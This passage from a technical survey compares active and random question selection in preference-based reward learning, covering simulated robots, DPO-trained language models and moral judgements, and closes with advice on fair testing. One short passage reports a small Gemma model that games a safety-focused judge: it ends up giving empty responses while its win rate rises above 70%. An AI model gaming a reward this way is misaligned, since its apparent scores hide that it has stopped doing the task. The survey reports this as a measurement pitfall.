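| Humanoid standing up, PEBBLE | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 | 210 |
| Humanoid standing up, batch cutting | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 | 210 |

Each score is an average of five runs. The advantage under false answers is large, but it was measured with γ set to the true error rate, which a designer wouldn't know. Overestimating the error rate seems fairly safe. When 20% of the answers were false on the walking task, setting γ to 30% made little difference, although the researchers expect a higher γ to require more questions in general. Setting γ to zero made performance much worse.

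Real mistakes also won't be spread evenly across batches. If someone has an independent 20% chance of getting each answer wrong, about a third of their batches of ten will contain three or more mistakes. With γ = 20%, each of those batches would eliminate the true reward, though perhaps not every reward that leads to similar behaviour. People presumably also make more mistakes on close comparisons, whereas the simulation flipped answers at random.

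### Asking for more than a choice

A comparison provides at most one bit, so another option is to ask for a more detailed answer. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) follow each comparison with a feature query, asking which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. They assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the reward gap. If β = 5 for these answers too, someone with weights (0.4, 0.6, −0.6) comparing trajectories A and B would name tilt about 38% of the time, compared with 13% for someone with weights (0.2, 0.9, −0.2). With the study's seven driving features, a comparison and a feature query together can provide up to 3.8 bits.

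Ten people answered 20 comparisons and 20 of these combined questions about driving. In ten test scenes, they chose the trajectory learned from the combined questions 74% of the time.

A pilot study also suggested that people compare trajectories more reliably when they have to name a feature. The estimated β was 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without. For a reward gap of 0.5, that means people would pick the better trajectory 94% of the time instead of 69%. However, the learner had chosen pairs that differed in only a few features, and those may be easier to compare anyway.

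Letting people skip the feature query helped in simulation, but accounting for possible skips when choosing questions did not. For one set of true weights, the learner's probability for those weights after 40 questions was 0.012 without skipping, 0.016 with skipping, and 0.003 when the learner also accounted for possible skips. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, their method for choosing questions, works badly with this model of skipping. Feature queries also require features that people can understand, which rules out most features inside a neural network.

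People can also say how strongly they prefer one trajectory. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compares these scaled answers with ordinary choices in two user studies. Scaled answers led to better predictions of held-out answers, whether the learner chose questions at random or by information gain. With scaled answers, information gain also did better than random selection. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes the same experiments, which used 120 trajectories and showed participants the one with the highest learned reward after every ten questions. A scale adds a source of error, because one person may say "much better" where another would say "slightly better".

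### Feedback in words

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, show the person one trajectory and ask how to improve it. Someone might type "move farther from the stove". The system has two encoders, networks that turn trajectories and sentences into vectors in the same space. Adding the sentence's vector to the trajectory's gives an imaginary improved trajectory, and the reward model learns two things from it:

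- The improved trajectory should have a higher reward than the original.
- It should also have a higher reward than the improvements that other sentences would have produced, because the person chose to mention the stove and not, say, the speed.

The active version chooses the trajectory for which the person's comment should provide the most information about the reward.

Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan, once using comparisons and once using language feedback, with 20 questions for each method. Language feedback took 11.3% less time per question, including typing, because people watched only one trajectory. They also rated the language system 23.9% higher on average and gave better ratings to the movements it learned. Nine people found language time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient, compared with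 six for language.

Another ten people compared active and random selection of the trajectories they commented on. Their ratings of the system were 8.31% higher on average with active selection, but the improvement in the learned movements wasn't statistically significant. There were only 32 trajectories to choose from, so 20 random choices would often have included the useful ones.

These time savings do not account for preparation. The encoders for the spoon task needed 321 recorded trajectories and 496 sentences, and Hirota and colleagues warn that the system may fail to interpret comments about objects missing from that data.

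### Counting minutes as well as questions

If a comparison takes 25 seconds, cutting that time by 11.3% saves about a minute over 20 questions. Most of the benefit of richer feedback therefore has to come from learning more per answer.

Suppose each coffee movement lasts ten seconds, and a comparison takes 25 seconds and provides 0.7 bits. A feature query that takes another ten seconds is worthwhile if it adds more than 0.28 bits, because further comparisons would provide that much in the same time. Ranking four movements takes 40 seconds of watching and perhaps 35 seconds of thinking. Three comparisons would take the same time, so the ranking has to provide at least 2.1 bits to match them. A perfect ranking could provide up to 4.6 bits, but several near-ties could easily bring it below 2.1.

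Waiting for a question also lowers the information rate. Adding the 45-second wait from the DemPref study to the 25-second comparison reduces it from 1.7 bits per minute to 0.6. A random question shown immediately would need to provide only 0.25 bits to match this rate.

### When the next question costs more than it's worth

The same accounting gives a stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues subtract each question's cost from its information gain and stop when even the best question has a negative net value. Because information gain has diminishing returns, n more questions can't be worth more in total than n times the best question available now:

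total information − total cost ≤ n × (best net value now) < 0

The rule is specific to information gain. With forced choices, a learner using volume removal could keep asking about identical trajectories forever.

Suppose the coffee robot is choosing among the four equally likely weight vectors from the earlier examples, and its pool contains only pairs B and F. Each question takes 20 seconds, and the person is willing to spend 100 seconds per bit, so a question must be expected to yield at least 0.2 bits to justify its time.

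| Question | Information gain | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| First: pair B | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Second: pair F | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Third: either pair again | 0.17 | −0.03 |

The robot stops after two questions, when the most likely vector has a probability of 90%. If each question took only ten seconds, the cost would be 0.1 bits and the robot would ask a third question.

Like the guarantee for greedy selection, the proof covers only lists of questions fixed in advance, so the rule can stop too early when the learner adapts to the answers. In the earlier example, with one vector at 90% and two at 5%, suppose each question costs 0.5 bits. The best question, whether the likely vector is correct, provides only 0.47 bits, so the rule stops. But asking it, then asking a second question if the answer is no, would provide 0.57 bits on average for an average cost of 0.55. Stopping therefore loses only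 about 0.02 bits on average.

Choosing the cost is harder than applying the rule. Bıyık and colleagues set ε by simulating 100 people and finding the cost at which the rule would stop once learning had levelled off. On 100 new simulated people, the rule stopped close to the point with the highest total information minus cost. The result was similar with a constant cost per question. But this measure counts a bit of information about a trivial preference as much as a bit about whether to avoid the laptop. Myers and colleagues' threshold on the expected value of information would stop the robot once no single answer was likely to improve its behaviour enough.

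### Showing the person what the robot has learned

The person may also want to decide when to stop, but they can't see the learner's posterior. Habibian and colleagues point out that people draw conclusions from the questions themselves. If one movement stacks the dishes and the other doesn't, people assume that the robot is still unsure about stacking, even if it only wanted to ask about height. The researchers therefore choose questions by

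information gain + λ × (probability the person assigns to what the robot has actually learned)

The second term comes from a model of how people interpret the robot's last few questions, and λ sets its importance. The resulting questions tend to keep settled features the same in both movements and vary the uncertain ones.

Ten people taught a robot to stack dishes by answering up to 12 questions, and could stop whenever they thought it was ready. The robot typically needed only two to four answers. When it chose questions by information gain alone, participants never felt confident enough to stop and answered all 12. With the combined score, they stopped after about six. In an earlier study with ten other people, the combined score also made questions easier to answer, with no significant difference in how well the learned behaviour matched people's preferences.

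The studies of scaled answers and language feedback played the robot's current best movement every few questions. Habibian and colleagues didn't test this simpler option. For the coffee robot, it would take about ten seconds each time and might be enough for the person to decide whether to continue.

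## Testing whether active selection beats random questions

A person can tell from watching the robot's best movement whether it is good enough to stop training, but not whether random questions would have produced it just as quickly. Finding that out requires training the learner twice, once on selected questions and once on random ones, with everything else kept the same. Researchers have made this comparison for simulated robots, language models and moral judgements, and random questions often do as well as selected ones.

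### Simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues compared active selection with random questions in their 2017 study. Their standard system trained three reward networks, drew ten candidate pairs of clips for every one it needed, and asked about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. A second version kept the three networks but chose pairs at random. A third used a single network with random pairs, which helps separate the benefit of averaging several networks from the benefit of choosing questions. They ran each version five times with 700 answers on the simulated robotics tasks, and three times with about 5,500 answers on the Atari games. A program gave all the answers and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

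On some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement made performance worse. Christiano and colleagues call this rule a crude approximation and would ideally have chosen pairs by the expected value of information. With three to five runs per version, it's hard to tell whether the rule or bad luck caused the worse results, but the experiments don't show that the rule reliably helps.

*PEBBLE* (2021), which introduced the baseline system used in several studies described earlier, compares random pairs with two active rules. One uses ensemble disagreement, and the other uses the entropy of a single predicted probability, which favours pairs with a predicted preference close to 50–50. Over ten runs, both rules beat random pairs at teaching a four-legged robot to walk. Neither did better than random pairs on the simpler two-legged walker and cheetah.

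Entropy has the same weakness as volume removal, but this simulated teacher was more reliable than real people are. It always picked the clip with the higher reward, so almost every question had a definite answer.

PEBBLE's other changes probably reduced the number of human answers needed by more than its choice of questions did. The robot explores by itself before the first question, so the early clips show varied behaviour. PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards for all past experience whenever the reward model changes. A hopping robot learned to do a backflip from 50 answers with PEBBLE, compared with 900 for a 2017 system. Both systems selected their questions actively, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

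The same year, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with less perfect teachers. Besides one that never errs, it includes teachers that:

- answer according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1
- give the wrong answer 10% of the time
- skip a pair if neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour
- call two clips equal if their rewards are close
- pay more attention to the end of a clip, so that the first of 50 time steps counts only 0.6% as much as the last.

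PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 system learned fairly well from teachers whose answers were correct, but often did badly with the two teachers that could choose the wrong clip.

Lee and colleagues also compared six ways of choosing pairs, again on the four-legged robot with ten runs each. The two uncertainty rules, disagreement and entropy, did best. Coverage, which spreads the questions as widely as possible over the observed states, was no better than random and took longer to compute. When the teacher could call two clips equal, the uncertainty rules received more of these answers than the other rules but still led to better walking. This fits the earlier finding that "about equal" answers are useful.

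However, the four-legged robot was the one task on which *PEBBLE* had already found an advantage. B-Pref's main comparison of selection rules left out its three other tasks, so it confirms the earlier result without showing that the result generalises. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement in all its experiments, on the grounds that disagreement reliably led to better policies than the other rules in B-Pref. If that judgement comes from B-Pref alone, it depends on one simulated robot.

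Later results suggest that where the pairs come from matters at least as much as the score used to choose them. QPA, which picks pairs at random from recent behaviour, usually beats PEBBLE, while choosing pairs by information gain hardly helped PreferenceEKF in 2026. DUO got good results in 2025, but it combines recent behaviour with a disagreement score, so its results don't show which of the two matters more.

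### Language models that learn from their own responses

Many developers now train language models on comparisons of responses with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It uses an implicit reward,

r(response) = β log[π(response) / π_ref(response)]

where π is the probability that the current model gives to the response and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. Here β controls how closely the model stays to that copy, not how consistently a person answers. Training raises the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded answers under this reward.

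Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection in an online version of DPO, where the model keeps generating new responses as it learns. The active rule has two steps:

1. Keep the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that it is least sure what to write.
2. Among those, ask about the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

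The random version picked pairs uniformly from the same kind of pool, with the same labelling budget. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples from each of three datasets covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. Each result is an average of three runs.

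The table shows how often the trained 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version on general instructions, according to each GPT-5 judge.

| Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

With two of the judges, the actively trained model was no better than the one it started from. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of judge, model and dataset. Each round of selection and training also took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 seconds with random selection.

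A high win rate didn't always mean a better model. In one run, a small Gemma model trained against a safety-focused judge gave shorter and shorter responses. After 500 steps, all 16 of its test responses were empty, yet its win rate had risen above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured the change in accuracy on standard benchmarks.

They found that active selection sometimes prevented this sort of collapse. With the same model and judge on the harmlessness data, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection but hardly changed with active selection. The standard deviation of the drop under random selection was 15.9 points, about what three runs would give if one lost 28 points and the other two lost almost nothing. The apparent benefit may therefore be due to one bad run.

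The general-instruction data also give little reason to expect active selection to protect against collapse. Of the six combinations that used a reward model as the judge, three lost more than nine points on average with random selection, the same number as with active selection.

### ActiveUltraFeedback and its 30 models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports much better results for some active rules. For each of about 60,000 prompts, it collects one response from each of 30 models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicts each response's quality, with lower and upper bounds. The selection rule picks two responses, a large language model judges them, and the ensemble learns from the result.

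The rules use the bounds differently:

- **InfoMax** picks the pair whose predicted answer is most uncertain.
- **DTS** draws a random score for each response from between its bounds and takes the highest. It then draws again until it gets a different winner.
- **MaxMinLCB** takes the response with the best worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the opponent it is least certain to beat.
- **DRTS** draws scores as DTS does, but pairs the highest from one draw with the lowest from another.
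- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair with the largest plausible quality gap.

The researchers then used each dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The scores below are improvements over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on the language benchmarks and 0.290 on the reward benchmark.

| Selection rule | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
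| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen (not active) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB were better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. DTS did badly because the responses it paired were too similar in quality. Its preferred and rejected responses differed by an average of only 0.27 points on the judge's five-point scale, compared with 0.96 for random pairs and 2.78 for DRTS.

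DeltaQwen, in the last row, always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family and treats the larger model's response as better. It needs no judge or uncertainty estimate, yet it had the highest language score. It did badly for the reward model, probably because its pairs were too alike. Beating random selection doesn't show that a method needs to be active, because a simple fixed rule may do so too.

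The advantage also depended on the training method. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, random pairs improved the language score by 0.166, while pairs chosen by DRTS improved it by 0.181. That difference is as large as the standard deviation between runs, so it could easily be chance.

For reward models, active selection may have no advantage over random pairs. When the researchers repeated the two best rules with five random seeds, the average improvements were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, close to the table's 0.278 for random pairs. The repeats may have used different settings, because the table uses settings tuned separately for each purpose. Random selection had no such settings to tune. The advantage for language models remained in the repeats, with average improvements of 0.114 and 0.101.

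### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Oh and colleagues | *ActiveUltraFeedback* |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate responses | Several from the model in training | One from each of 30 models |
| Judges | Three reward models, three GPT-5 versions | One large language model |
| Budget | 10,000 examples per dataset, 625 training steps | One pair for each of about 60,000 prompts |
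| Time of selection | During training | Before training |
| Measures | Win rate and benchmark accuracy | Four language benchmarks and a reward benchmark |

The candidate pool is probably the main reason. Responses from a single model tend to be similar in quality, so a selection rule has less to choose from. *ActiveUltraFeedback* provides some direct evidence. When DRTS could use only the 15 largest models, its improvement fell from 0.112 to 0.017, which is lower than random selection achieved with the full pool. With the five largest and five smallest models, the improvement was still 0.090. The paper doesn't report random selection on the restricted pools, so we don't know how much of DRTS's advantage remained.

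Large gaps also mean different things in the two studies. In DPO, one factor in the size of the update from a pair is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the recorded answer. An implicit reward gap of 3 corresponds to a predicted 95% chance that one response wins. When such predictions are well calibrated, 1 − p averages about 0.09, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no gap. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested chooses the largest implicit gaps, so it may pick preferences that the model has mostly learned already.

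*ActiveUltraFeedback* avoids this because it finishes the dataset before training starts. At that point π and π_ref are the same, so the implicit gap is zero for every pair. A large quality gap then makes the judge's answer more reliable but doesn't imply that the model has already learned that preference. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it by running the same rule before and during training.

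Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, similarly say that rules based on quality gaps significantly reduce performance because they ignore what the model already knows. *Less is More* (2025), one of the methods they criticise, instead reports better results from selected data than from the full dataset.

DOTA estimates how strongly each pair of responses would change the current model. An exact calculation would require running both the current model and the frozen copy, so DOTA uses an approximation that needs less computation, based on how likely the current model is to produce each response. It also chooses prompts before generating most of the responses, whereas *Less is More* generates responses to every prompt and then discards most of them. On models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, DOTA cut total computation to about a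 third and matched the performance of training on all the data across 13 tasks. But training on a random third of the prompts would also reduce computation, so the saving alone doesn't show that DOTA chooses well.

The same issue affects *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Generating 30 responses per prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, judging all of them took another 600, and selecting the pairs took 32. In normal use, the judge would score only two responses per prompt, which would take about 40 hours. Random selection could choose two models before generating anything, so generation would also take about 40 hours. In total, active selection would take roughly 670 GPU-hours and random selection 80. Even if active selection needed only a sixth of the prompts, it would take about 110 hours, still more than random selection's 80. Its main benefit is that it needs fewer judgements, which matters far more when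 people make them.

### Moral judgements that change

In all these experiments, the judge's preferences stay the same. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) study what happens when preferences change, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Their example is deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney, given features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. In an earlier study, people answered 60 of these comparisons on each of ten days. For many participants, the importance of each feature changed noticeably between days. On some repeated questions, 10–18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice.

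Keswani and colleagues simulated 50 people per condition, varying the number of features from 3 to 15 and the number of comparisons from 5 to 50. They measured how well the learner predicted answers to 1,000 new comparisons. One active method asked about pairs near the current boundary between predicted answers, and the other chose pairs by information gain. Both beat random questions as long as the simulated person's preferences were linear and stable.

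The simulated people's preferences then changed. Some began to care about only one feature, some began to consider features they had ignored, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features and an early change to the most important one, choosing questions by information gain beat random questions again within ten comparisons. With ten features and the same change after 20 or 30 comparisons, neither active method beat random questions again within the 50-comparison limit, and sometimes both did worse.

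A change in preferences hurts active selection more than random selection because active selection uses earlier answers both to estimate the weights and to choose the next question. Suppose the coffee robot has asked 20 questions to learn exactly how its owner trades laptop distance against cup tilt. If a baby then arrives and the owner cares mostly about distance to people, those answers are misleading, and they also lead the robot to keep asking about the old trade-off. Random selection doesn't have the second problem. A learner that gradually discounts old answers might recover faster, but the simulations didn't include one.

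Active selection also had less of an advantage when the learner assumed the wrong model of how people choose. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who followed if-then rules, while the learner assumed they used a weighted sum of features. Selecting questions by information gain was slightly better than selecting them at random when there were many features, but with few features both active methods were often no better or worse than random selection. Hiding features from the learner reduced the accuracy of all three methods and narrowed the gap between them.

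Choosing questions by information gain still beat random selection when simulated people had fixed weights but made errors on close comparisons, even with a lot of noise. But when their weights varied slightly from one question to the next, active selection did about the same as random in almost every test. The Bradley-Terry model assumes fixed weights, so a simulation that uses it to generate answers tends to overstate how well active selection would work with people whose priorities shift.

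### Running a fair test

Suppose a team wants to know whether information gain is worth using on the coffee robot. The comparison should work as follows.

1. **Give both learners the same start.** They should have the same pool of pairs, initial answers, features, reward model and training procedure. If the active learner uses an ensemble, the random one needs it too.
2. **Include a simple alternative.** Many random pairs may show nearly identical movements. A third learner should therefore choose at random after discarding those pairs. If it does as well as the active learner, the filter is enough.
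3. **Repeat the comparison with different seeds.** Each seed fixes the simulated person and the starting data, and every learner runs once with it.
4. **Vary the number of features.** Three, eight and 20 would be a reasonable range. The rest of the task should stay the same, unlike in the Park and Collins simulations.
5. **Test predictions on new random pairs.** Neither learner should have chosen them. The team should report close and easy comparisons separately, as Park and Collins did.
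6. **Test the final behaviour.** In simulation, this means the true reward of the movement that the robot finally chooses. With people, it means a comparison in which they don't know which learner produced which movement.
7. **Break the assumptions.** Some simulated people should change their minds halfway through, care about a missing feature or make more mistakes than the learner expects.
8. **Record the cost.** This includes computing time and the minutes people spend watching, answering and waiting, as well as any answers used for pre-training.

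Step 3 usually needs more runs than researchers do. A standard rule of thumb for detecting a difference 80% of the time is

runs per method ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

In the QPA experiments on four-legged walking, scores had a standard deviation of about 300 points. With five runs per method, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 540 points or more, on a task where training on the true reward scored 925. Many published comparisons could therefore miss a useful improvement or report one that was due to chance.

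Using the same seeds for every learner can reduce the number of runs needed. If prediction accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 44 independent runs per method. If the difference between two learners with the same seed has a standard deviation of 3 points, about eight pairs of runs are enough, or slightly more to allow for the small sample.

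The main result should be the number of answers each learner needs to reach a useful target, such as 90% accuracy on new pairs. A plot of accuracy against human minutes should accompany it, to account for questions that take longer to answer and time spent waiting.

The team should then run the test with real people. Each participant could answer 30 questions from the active learner, 30 random ones and 20 shared test questions. At 25 seconds each, that takes about 33 minutes, excluding any waiting time. The active and random questions should alternate so that tiredness and changes of mind affect both learners equally. Each learner should be trained only on the answers to its own questions.

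Twenty test questions measure a learner's accuracy for one person only to within about 9 percentage points (one standard error), so the team needs to combine results from many people. With 12 participants, the error falls to about 2.6 points if the answers are independent. Repeating some questions would also show how consistent people are. If they give the same answer to 82% of the repeated questions, and errors are independent and equally likely on every question, each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. No learner could then predict more than 90% of their answers, so a score of 88% would be close to the maximum.

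### Diagnosing wasted questions

If active selection does worse than random questions, the team can often find out why from the record of questions and answers. The team should save the learner's prediction before each answer, along with the features of both trajectories.

Some patterns that look bad are normal. Predictions near 50–50 are a problem only if the person is also unsure. An active learner may also predict answers to its own questions less accurately than answers to random ones, because it selects hard questions. Higher accuracy on its own questions is more worrying, since it suggests that they covered only a small part of the behaviour space and that the learner predicts poorly elsewhere.

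| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers are close to 50–50 when pairs are repeated | The trajectories are too similar, or the score rewards questions that nobody can answer | Swap the two sides and ask again. Compare the person's consistency on random pairs, and try information gain if the learner uses volume removal or entropy. |
| The model already predicted most of the answers | The score favours large predicted gaps, the model isn't updating between questions, or the pool has no useful pairs left | Look at the saved predictions and the highest information gain in the pool. If that is low, stop or add new trajectories. |
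| Many pairs are near-duplicates | The learner picks the top-scoring pairs as a batch, the pool is too narrow, or synthesis keeps finding the same local peak | Measure how far each new pair's feature difference is from earlier ones. Try smaller batches, a diversity rule or a wider pool. |
| The posterior shrinks but the behaviour doesn't change | The remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the best movement, or the search for better movements is failing | Find the best movement for several reward functions from the posterior. If they are all the same, stop asking. If they differ, choose questions that distinguish them. |
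| Accuracy is good on chosen pairs but poor on random ones | The questions cover too little of the behaviour space, the reward model is overfitting, or a feature is missing | Test on new pairs of both kinds and look for what the errors have in common. Retrain with some random questions mixed in. |
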